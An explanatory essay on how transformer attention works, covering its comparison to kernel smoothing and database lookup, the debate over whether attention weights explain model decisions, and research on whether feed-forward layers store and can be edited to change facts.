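"Similarity" is a loose word here too. By Shalizi's own definition, a kernel should be largest when its two inputs are identical, but a dot product also grows with the length of the vectors. For example, if the query is the single number 1 and the two keys are 1 and 3, the scores are 1 and 3. The key that equals the query gets only 12% of the weight, and the other key gets 88%. According to Oliver's Notes, this can't happen if all the keys have the same length, because the weights are then exactly those of a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve centred on the query.

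The statistical description can also suggest things that aren't true of a transformer. People usually smooth data to reduce noise in observed outcomes, such as prices. An attention head has no observed outcomes, since it computes its values from the same tokens as its keys. As *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes, the 1964 method measures similarity by distance alone, while attention learns what to count as similar.

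### Why a query means little on its own

In the film network, a person could read a key such as "Blade Runner, directed by" and know what it was for. People often describe a transformer's queries as if they could be read the same way. Perla's slides give the standard interpretation, in which the query contains what a token is looking for and the key contains the type of information a token provides.

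Shalizi objects that queries and keys affect the output only through their scores, and many different queries and keys produce the same scores. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 0) have a dot product of 2. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−1, 2) and (0, 1), and their dot product is still 2. Rotating every query and key in a head the same way changes their numbers without changing what the model does.

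The algebra is short. Suppose the matrices M and N turn the vectors u and v of two tokens into a query and a key. If a rotation R then turns both, the new score is

$$(RMu)\cdot(RNv) = u^T M^T (R^T R)\,N v = (Mu)\cdot(Nv)$$

which is the old score, because R and its transpose cancel out. Training has no reason to prefer one version, since, as *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) notes, the error that training reduces depends on the two matrices only through their product. A researcher who finds that the first number in a query is large has therefore learned very little. The product of the matrices is more informative, because it determines which tokens match.

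Attention can even be written without queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues multiply the query and key matrices together in advance, and the blog Made of Bugs gives working code for this. Nobody runs models this way because it takes far more computation. With the sizes the blog uses for GPT-3, a large model from 2020, each head would need roughly 1,900 times as many multiplications. Queries and keys are partly a way to save computation, and the machine learning writer Chris McCormick (2025) has proposed different names that reflect this. He merges the query and key matrices into one that produces a "pattern" for selecting tokens, and calls what a selected token passes on a "message".

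Many current models allow less freedom because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that an extra rotation then cancels out only if it turns each of these pairs separately. For a head with 128 numbers per query, this leaves 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for rotations in general. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for all such changes, including changes of scale. Shalizi's point still holds in these models, but for a much smaller set of matrices.

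### What each description helps a reader predict

The lookup metaphor correctly suggests that a model can copy an invented name from much earlier in a document, even if the name never appeared in its training data. But it is a poor guide to how much computation attention needs. A program takes about as long to find an entry in an ordinary dictionary of a hundred entries as in one of a million, because it can go almost straight to the right one. Standard attention compares every query with every visible key, so four times as much text requires about sixteen times as many comparisons, as Perla notes.

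Kernel smoothing correctly conveys the amount of computation, since the statistician also has to compare the new flat with every past sale. It also leads readers to expect a blended output and suggests ways to change the design. For example, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives forms of attention that can ignore some tokens completely by replacing the Gaussian kernel with others. But the word "smoothing" gives little hint that a head can copy one token almost perfectly. Neither description explains what counts as a match in a trained head.

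Knowing that attention is an old statistical method might also lead people to expect too little of transformers, an inference Shalizi explicitly rejects. He writes that researchers worked on kernel methods for years and achieved nothing like what language models can do. The attention formula describes one operation, and a model's abilities depend on training many such operations together with the feed-forward layers.

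How much either description explains depends on what the reader already knows. Shalizi could follow the mathematics in Vaswani and colleagues' paper but couldn't see what attention was supposed to do until he recognised it as kernel smoothing. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook for economists, says the same comparison makes the transformer's "magic" less mysterious. Perla, who also teaches economists, uses both descriptions. He reminds his students about kernel regression and, just afterwards, calls attention a "fuzzy look-up table".

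These are teachers' judgements and one reader's experience, not tests of what students learn. Shalizi doubts that many people will find the statistical version clearer, and calls his own education "weird". Someone who has never encountered kernels is like the people who learned about batteries from reservoirs they didn't understand. A programmer may do better with the dictionary, if told that it returns a blend. For a reader who knows neither programming nor statistics, the example with 10, 20 and 30 is probably the best place to start, because it requires only a weighted average.

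## What did the name "attention" lead researchers to believe?

The name "attention" compares the mechanism to something people do, while "query", "key" and "value" compare it to a database. For several years, many researchers treated attention weights as a record of which words a model had based its decision on. Critics see this as the kind of mistake a misleading name produces. The mistake is well documented, but it is harder to show that the name contributed to it.

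### An old complaint about names

Programmers gave human names to parts of AI programs long before transformers existed. McDermott (1976) mocked the habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, calling names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" wishful mnemonics because they describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. He wrote that a researcher who uses such a name may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He suggested calling the code something like "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding.

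According to Paine's (2009) *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post about the paper, McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes. He spent three pages on the label "is a", which programmers used to connect items in a store of facts. The effect of an "is a" link between "Fido" and "dog" depends entirely on the code that uses it, even though the link looks like a piece of knowledge.

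McDermott's remedy also works on claims about transformers if we replace "attention" with "G0034". "G0034 gives each token a weighted average of the other tokens' values" is as true as it was with the original word. But the new name makes it clear that "The model's G0034 was on the word 'waste', so that word decided the answer" needs an argument to support it.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) later made a similar complaint about their own field in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They objected to "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings imply things that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity", "fear" and "thought vectors". Once such a term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. Lipton and Steinhardt mention attention only as one of the mental words that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky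 thought covered several different processes.

Shalizi calls the use of the word "attention" in transformers "at best a joke" and wants McDermott's argument back in the basic AI curriculum. He writes that human attention is selective and depends on the state a person is in, whereas the formula gives some weight to every available vector, based only on similarity.

### How human attention compares

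Psychologists have disagreed about how selective human attention is, which weakens Shalizi's point about selectivity. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) review the research alongside the transformer in *From Cognition to Computation*. People at a noisy party can follow one conversation, and in 1958 Donald Broadbent explained this ability with a filter that keeps other information out. Anne Treisman proposed in 1964 that the mind only turns the other conversations down. Softmax is closer to Treisman's theory because it gives poor matches small weights.

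Zhao and colleagues also count the use of context as a similarity. People recognise a loaf of bread faster in a kitchen than on a beach, and they interpret an ambiguous word from the sentence around it. A transformer's vector for "bank" likewise depends on whether "river" or "loan" came before it.

Human attention and transformer attention differ most clearly in capacity. In a 1999 experiment, people watched a video and counted basketball passes, and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A transformer doesn't have to divide a single limited supply of attention in this way. Each token's weights must sum to one, but every token has its own set of weights in every head of every layer. With the eight heads and six layers of the 2017 decoder, a five-token sentence has 240 sets, and a longer text has more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention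 helps people cope with limited processing, while in a transformer it extracts relationships within the data. A model can still miss a sentence in a long document, but the limit shown in the gorilla experiment is a poor explanation for that.

People also direct their attention deliberately, for example when they look for a friend in a crowd. Psychologists call this top-down attention, as opposed to the bottom-up kind that a sudden noise attracts. Zhao and colleagues describe the transformer's attention as entirely driven by data, without goals or intentions.

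This is right about the design, but both it and Shalizi's point about a person's state can make the operation sound more rigid than it is. A token's query depends on its current vector, which may already contain information from earlier text. If a prompt begins with "List every date in this letter", the instruction can change the queries of all the tokens that follow, and therefore which tokens get high weights. A task can influence attention in this limited sense, even though the formula has no separate term for goals.

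*From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) contrasts how neuroscientists and machine learning engineers work. Neuroscientists usually study the effects of top-down signals separately from how the brain generates them. Engineers train the part of a network that computes the attention weights together with the parts that use them, because parts trained separately don't work well together.

Judging the comparison also requires a definition of human attention, and researchers disagree about what that is. Gros cites a 2019 paper called "No one knows what attention is" and a 2024 paper called "We know what attention is!"

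### Do the weights explain a decision?

The dispute about explanations began with networks older than the transformer. A typical one read a film review word by word and produced a vector for each position. An attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, which a final step used to classify the review as positive or negative. Researchers often displayed the weights by shading the words, using darker shades for higher weights. If "waste" was dark in a negative review, a reader could easily conclude that the word had made the network call the review negative.

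Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on eight datasets for text classification and two for question answering. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's vector, and how much it changed when they removed the word. The attention weights often had little correlation with these measures, although the two measures agreed well with each other.

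Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would give the same answer, either by shuffling the existing weights among the words or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals. In one negative review, the network had put most of its weight on "waste" and given the review a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found a set of weights that emphasised entirely different words and still gave 0.01. They concluded that attention weights largely fail to provide meaningful explanations.

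To see how this can happen in a simplified case, suppose a review has three words and each position contributes one number to the verdict, with negative numbers indicating a bad review. The network processes each word in context, so the vector at each position can also contain information about the other words.

| Numbers at the three positions | Result with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Result with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
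|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |
| −3, −3, −3 | −3 | −3 |

In the first row, only the last position contains the bad news, so the result depends heavily on that position's weight. In the second, the network has already spread the bad news to every position, so any set of weights gives the same result. The weights apply to positions, and a position can contain much more than its own word.

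Jain and Wallace's paper seems to have contradicted what many researchers assumed. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, a 2023 thesis, says their claim "surprised the field".

### The reply

Two months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were poor but challenged the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights after training, separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any actual network would produce those weights. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, because an average film review in the data had 179 tokens, and they could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output the same.

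Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the idea that an explanation must be the only one possible. If a network could have made the same prediction in two ways, describing the way it did is still informative.

They ran four tests of their own. The table gives F1 scores from three of them on four tasks: diagnosing diabetes, telling chronic from acute anaemia, and judging the sentiment of single sentences and of whole film reviews. An F1 score combines the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

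| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original network, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
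| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the original network with equal weights for every word. On two further tasks, both sorting news by topic, this lowered the score by less than one point out of 100. They dropped both tasks because a network that hardly needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its decisions.

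They also trained the original network eight more times from different random starting points to see how much this alone changed the weights. The weights stayed similar for single sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients.

The simple network in the table processed each word without information about its neighbours. It did better with weights borrowed from the original network than with weights it learned itself. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, even for a different network.

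Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network, called an adversary, to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights one text at a time. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method could move all the weight to one arbitrary word, but the adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. Even so, one adversary scored 0.905 on film reviews, as good as the original, with weights that differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

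When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave those weights to the simple network, it scored 0.700, well below its result with equal weights. They took this as evidence that ordinary training puts something meaningful into the weights that an adversary can't easily imitate. But the result also supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that a network can judge film reviews as well as the original while producing weights that are worse than equal weights for finding the important words. Someone who knew only the network's accuracy couldn't tell that a shaded picture of its weights was misleading.

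Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to the person reading it, while a faithful one describes what produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought their results did not undermine the use of attention for plausible explanations, but should worry anyone who wanted it to provide a single faithful one.

They also said that judging plausibility requires tests with people. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports such tests, measuring how well explanations based on attention improved people's understanding of a model. It concludes that attention can't serve as an explanation. However, helping people understand a model is different from describing it faithfully, and failing at one doesn't prove failing at the other.

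### What the weights can show in a transformer

Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, and Jain and Wallace's firmest conclusions, concern an older type of network and mostly the task of classifying single texts. Attention matters less for that task than for translation, where equal weights make a network much worse. Jain and Wallace found it harder to shuffle the weights without changing the output when the network had to answer questions about news articles.

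In one respect, transformers make attention weights harder to interpret, because every layer mixes information between positions. For example, when the induction head completes "Ada" with "Quill", its weights show that it uses the vector at "Quill", but not that an earlier head put information about "Ada" there.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that attention agreed poorly with newer measures of importance too, but in the transformer it tested, those measures also agreed poorly with one another. Disagreement with attention therefore can't show which measure is wrong, so Jain and Wallace's first test is much weaker evidence when applied to transformers.

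*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) studies the question mathematically in a simple attention-based model. It concludes that methods applied after training, such as changing the input and observing the output, can give more useful insights than attention weights alone. It also describes research in which how useful attention was as an explanation depended heavily on the task. Other research it describes found that attention in transformers followed the grammatical structure of sentences, which makes the weights better suited to describing a model's general behaviour than to explaining one decision.

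High weights are especially misleading in attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of weight but carry little meaning. The usual example is the first token in a text. Every later token can attend to it, and Elhage and colleagues found that some heads attend to it by default when nothing matches.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed how much models depend on this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. To save memory, they let Meta's Llama-2-13B use only the 1,024 most recent tokens of a long book. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent, perplexity was 5.40. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their meaning hardly mattered.

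A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other a vector of length 0.5, over five times as long. Someone who takes "attention" literally would look only at the weights and conclude that the model is especially interested in the start of the text.

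Accounting for the length of these vectors is one of several fixes researchers have tried. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists others, including forms of attention that ignore some tokens completely and training methods that guide the weights. It also mentions a more basic objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when there are already other ways to measure a word's importance.

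The weights do determine exactly how much of each value goes into a head's average, so they can help researchers find a possible route for information, such as the one from "Quill" to the next token. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that route, researchers have to disrupt it, as Olsson and colleagues did when they switched off individual heads.

### Human terms in papers and in the news

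"Attention" is one human word among many in AI research. Cheng, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how human the surrounding language is, which they describe in *AnthroScore*. Their program takes a sentence about a technical system, hides the system's name and asks a language model which pronoun would fit the gap. In "The model understands the question", "she" is a reasonable replacement for "the model". In "We stored the model on a disk", "it" is much more likely. The score is

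$$\log\frac{P(\text{human pronouns})}{P(\text{non-human pronouns})}$$

so zero means that both kinds are equally likely, and a higher score means more human-like language.

Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to about 15 years of research papers and to news articles about research. Scores in the papers rose steadily, and papers about language models scored highest. Headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

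We can learn little about the word "attention" from this trend. The program scores how a sentence describes "the model", so "The model computes attention weights" should score much the same as "The model computes averaging weights". A higher score also doesn't mean that researchers have changed their beliefs, because language models answer questions and write summaries, and sentences that report this naturally use verbs that usually go with people. The gap between papers and headlines could arise because journalists pick up human terms from researchers or because they add their own.

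The effect of wording is easier to trace in Mitchell's examples. Researchers often name tests after the abilities they hope to measure, as in the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs scored higher than people on tests like these, one headline described computers as "getting better than humans at reading". The name of a test probably made such a headline easier to write, but journalists might well have been just as excited if the test had been called G0034.

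Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that experts, too, describe AI systems as if they had intentions, and so can assume that the systems understand, which is the point in question. Mitchell quotes a leader of the AlphaGo team as saying that the program, which plays the board game Go, "thought it would win".

### The case for keeping the name

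Engineers need a name for the operation. Using a label like McDermott's "G0034" is a good exercise for one piece of code, but a textbook full of such labels would be unreadable. Many readers would have to look up more literal names such as "kernel smoothing."

Specialists can also use a word without believing everything it suggests. Mitchell accepts that the people who built AlphaGo know it doesn't think as humans do. She argues that such shorthand can still mislead the public and "unconsciously shape" how experts think about their own systems. She may be right, but she supports this claim with quotations and doesn't test it.

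Human terms can be useful even when nobody takes them literally. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. An observer can predict the program's next move more easily by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its code, without deciding whether it really wants anything. Similarly, "this head looks for the subject of the sentence" is a good summary if researchers can use it to correctly predict which tokens will get high weights in new sentences.

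Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to remove all such language from research either, because a properly qualified comparison can be a source of ideas. Vaishnav (2023) used one such comparison in *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture*. People can direct visual attention to a place or to a feature such as a colour, and Vaishnav added attention layers modelled on each kind to an image-recognition network. The new networks learned the hardest tasks in a set of 23 visual puzzles much more efficiently. This shows that the layers helped, but an engineer who had never read any psychology might have designed similar ones.

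The comparison can also help psychology. Gros wants neuroscientists to test whether principles that work in machine learning apply to the brain. He suggests, for instance, that bottom-up attention could be a more limited variant of what transformers do.

### Did the name cause the belief?

There is good evidence that many researchers treated attention weights as explanations. The name could easily have encouraged this, because people usually attend to what they consider important. Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter, tested whether the belief was true. None of the experiments in the dispute varied the name, so they don't show whether it caused the belief.

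The belief may have had other sources besides the name. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who introduced this kind of attention in a translation network in 2014, also called it "alignment". They printed grids of the weights, which mostly matched English words with the right French ones. Those grids gave researchers a reason to trust the weights, whatever they were called. The weights are also positive and sum to one, so they look like shares of responsibility, and a network produces them without extra work. A researcher who knew them only as "averaging weights" might have shaded the same words and drawn the same conclusion.

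The most direct testimony about the name comes from Shalizi, who struggled to understand the operation. His experience suggests that the word can make the operation harder to understand, though he also blames the opaque literature. Experiments on metaphor in general make some effect plausible, since metaphorical words changed people's beliefs slightly on average. But most of the participants were not experts reading about their own field, and knowledge of a subject may weaken the effect.

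The name may have contributed to the belief, but researchers still questioned it. They still call the operation attention, but since 2019 they have tested its weights against alternatives, corrected them for the length of the value vectors, and switched off attention heads to see what changes.

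## Does a language model store its answers like a database?

In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, 45% thought that an AI system answers a question by finding the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Another 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the survey's public data, reports these figures. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research conducted the survey. The sample was weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

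Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word guessing and 44% choosing the database. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites user studies in which people similarly confused generating text with searching for it.

The poll's two most popular answers, "guessing the next word" and "looking it up", could both be true. "Guessing the next word" describes what a model produces, not where the information comes from, and a program could in principle choose each next word by finding it in a table. So the poll's question has a simple answer only if nothing in the weights works like a table, and researchers disagree about whether anything does.

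### Why a complete table is impossible

The simplest database would have one row for every possible prompt. Suppose a model has a list of 50,000 tokens and every prompt is exactly 20 tokens long. The number of rows is then

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}$$

A table with an answer for every possible 20-token prompt would need about 10^94 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^60 made sense, the table would need 10^34 rows, and real prompts are often much longer than 20 tokens. The largest models in the experiments below have about 8 billion weights.

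A table is feasible for very short prompts. A table of all two-token prompts needs only 2.5 billion rows, which is why a transformer with a single attention layer can behave much like a table of three-token patterns. Each extra token multiplies the number of rows by 50,000.

The counting argument rules out a separate stored answer for every prompt, but a model could still have a smaller store of facts and a way to get from many different prompts to the same fact. "The capital of France is" and "France's main city and seat of government is" could both lead to one entry for Paris. Counting can't show whether a model contains such entries, so researchers have looked for them in the weights.

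### Memories in the feed-forward layers

They have looked mostly in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's formula, without its constant terms, as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^T)\,V$$

K and V are the layer's two matrices. Each row of K is a key, and the same row of V is its value. The layer scores a token's vector x against every key, and the function f sets negative scores to zero. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its key's score. A key and its value make one memory cell, which corresponds to one unit of the layer.

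Unlike the keys and values in attention, those in a feed-forward layer are weights, so they exist before anyone asks a question. In this respect the layer is more like a database than attention is. It also has no softmax, so if no key matches, the scores can all be zero and the layer adds almost nothing.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 cells in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every key's texts, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. In the lower layers, a typical key responded to texts that ended in a particular word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, keys responded to topics and meanings, such as television shows or a range of times.

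The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, they matched for up to 3.5% of cells, far more than the roughly 0.0004% expected from random guesses but far less than in a working database, where nearly every key would lead to its own value.

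The layer's output also seldom came from one cell. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single cell. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two active cells each add a score to three possible next words:

| | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 3 | 0 | 2 |
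| Second cell | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first cell's top prediction is Paris and the second's is Rome, but the layer predicts London. A lookup that returned the best entry could only have returned Paris or Rome.

Some cells did determine the output on their own. When a layer's prediction matched at least one cell's, the predicted word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of", in 60% of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in individual cells and build everything else by combining cells.

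A key that responds to a range of times stores a pattern, which is much less than a fact. But the name "key-value memory" made it easy to conclude that the layer stores facts, and that idea is still current. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

### Changing one fact

If a model stores facts in particular places, researchers should be able to find a fact and change it. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Damai Dai and colleagues looked for the units that most affected a model's answers to fill-in-the-blank questions. They traced each fact, for example that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, to a handful of units, which they called knowledge neurons. Suppressing these units made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.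 They acknowledged testing only fill-in-the-blank questions and left open whether a model can reason with the facts it stores.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation from the first run, then measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

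In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

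They then tried to rewrite facts with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The researchers first find the key by recording the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" after various random texts. Next, they search for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible about what else it predicts for the Space Needle. Finally, they replace W with

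$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T$$

Here k is the key, C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, and Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly the new value for k. The formula gives the change that does this while disturbing the other stored values least.

For example, a memory with two keys and single numbers as values might have W = (3, 5), so that the key (1, 0) returns 3 and the key (0, 1) returns 5. To make the first key return 7, the formula adds (4, 0) to W, which becomes (7, 5). The second key still returns 5, but a key between the two, such as (0.6, 0.8), now returns 8.2 instead of 5.8. Unlike changing a row in a database, editing one key's value here also changes what every overlapping key returns.

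Even so, ROME worked well on the tests that Meng and colleagues designed. They edited thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, slightly less than the 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about his collaboration with "a fellow physician" and credited him with the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

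### Where a fact is and where to change it

A successful edit seems to confirm that the researchers found where the fact is stored. If facts have locations, an edit should work best in the layer where causal tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

Edits did not work better in the layers where tracing had located a fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers there was hardly any relationship. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet they could be edited successfully in layers 4 to 9. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this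 to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still added at most about three percentage points to the variation explained.

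One hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because a large enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can override the contributions of several others. ROME also searches for whatever value produces the new answer, so its edit may succeed in a layer that contributed little to the original answer.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a more detailed explanation based on experiments with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tested which layers have to process the name "Angela Merkel" for the model to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They let only some layers process her name and replaced the activations in the rest with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model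 still answered "German", it didn't need the replaced layers to process her name.

For most facts, the model needed several layers but could skip others in between. In the Merkel example, the path includes layers 4 and 8 but none between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, usually longer and deeper in the model, that gave the same answer when the researchers forced the model to use it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a step the model needs, and that this step may not be where the information is stored.

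The work on knowledge neurons has a similar problem. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the search for these neurons on 20 prompts and finds many of the same neurons for nearly every prompt. Neurons that stored the fact about Paris should differ from those that stored a fact about Jupiter. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero should have made the right answer less likely if they stored it, but made it more likely by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper compares the neurons to highway signs, because changing a sign affects where drivers end up even though the sign doesn't contain the destination. It leaves open whether the same is true of BERT, the older model that Dai and colleagues studied, in which information flows in both directions along a sentence.

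There is also new evidence that a single unit can strongly affect what a model recalls. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place, whatever the sentence is about. They tested 200 well-known names in Qwen2.5-7B, and for 99% of them the best candidate was in the first six layers. When they reversed the activation of the unit for Barack Obama and tripled its size, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Recall dropped selectively in this way for 131 of the 200 names.

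Yona and colleagues also replaced names with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and switched on one person's unit at that letter. On the 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time with the right person's unit and 1.8% of the time with another person's. A person's unit usually also responded to misspellings of the name and to its forms in other languages.

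These units are more like an index entry that leads to facts about Obama than a record of those facts. One unit affects the answers to many questions, so the facts are probably elsewhere, perhaps spread over later layers as Hochman and colleagues describe. The effect was much weaker in the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested, so it may depend on how a model was trained.

### Does an edited model know the new fact?

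A person who learns that a company has moved to Rome also knows that it is no longer in Paris and that its staff now work in Italy. Early tests of edited models measured much less, often only whether a model could repeat the new fact when the question was reworded. In one harder test, researchers edited a model to say that the software engineer Watts Humphrey attended Harvard instead of Trinity College, then asked it in which city he had studied. The answer should change from Dublin to Boston. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that editing methods succeeded about 50% of the time on tests like this, compared with 90% on simple rephrasing.

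Niu and colleagues added two tests of their own, on reversed facts and on synonyms. The table shows how GPT-2 XL completed some prompts before and after ROME edits:

| Edit | Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's capital becomes Rome | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa | Rome |
| | Ottawa is the capital of | Canada | Canada's federalist system of government |
| A lawyer treats toothache | To treat my toothache, I should see a | dentist | lawyer |
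| | To treat my tooth pain, I should see a | dentist | dentist |

An ordinary database would pass the first of these tests because it would store Canada and its capital in one row, which a program could search by either entry. The edited model is more like a printed phone book, where you can easily look up a number by name but not a name by number. Meng and colleagues had already reported that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

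Niu and colleagues also used the search for knowledge neurons to study grammar. In BERT, they found one unit for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural unit made other plural words, such as "several", less likely too. But it also affected "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun without requiring one, so the unit seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching such units off changed the model's final choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

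"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that the idea of facts stored in feed-forward layers is "at best, an oversimplification". It argues that these layers store patterns in how words are used, which don't amount to knowledge, and that researchers should stop relying on "misbegotten metaphors about knowledge and human reasoning".

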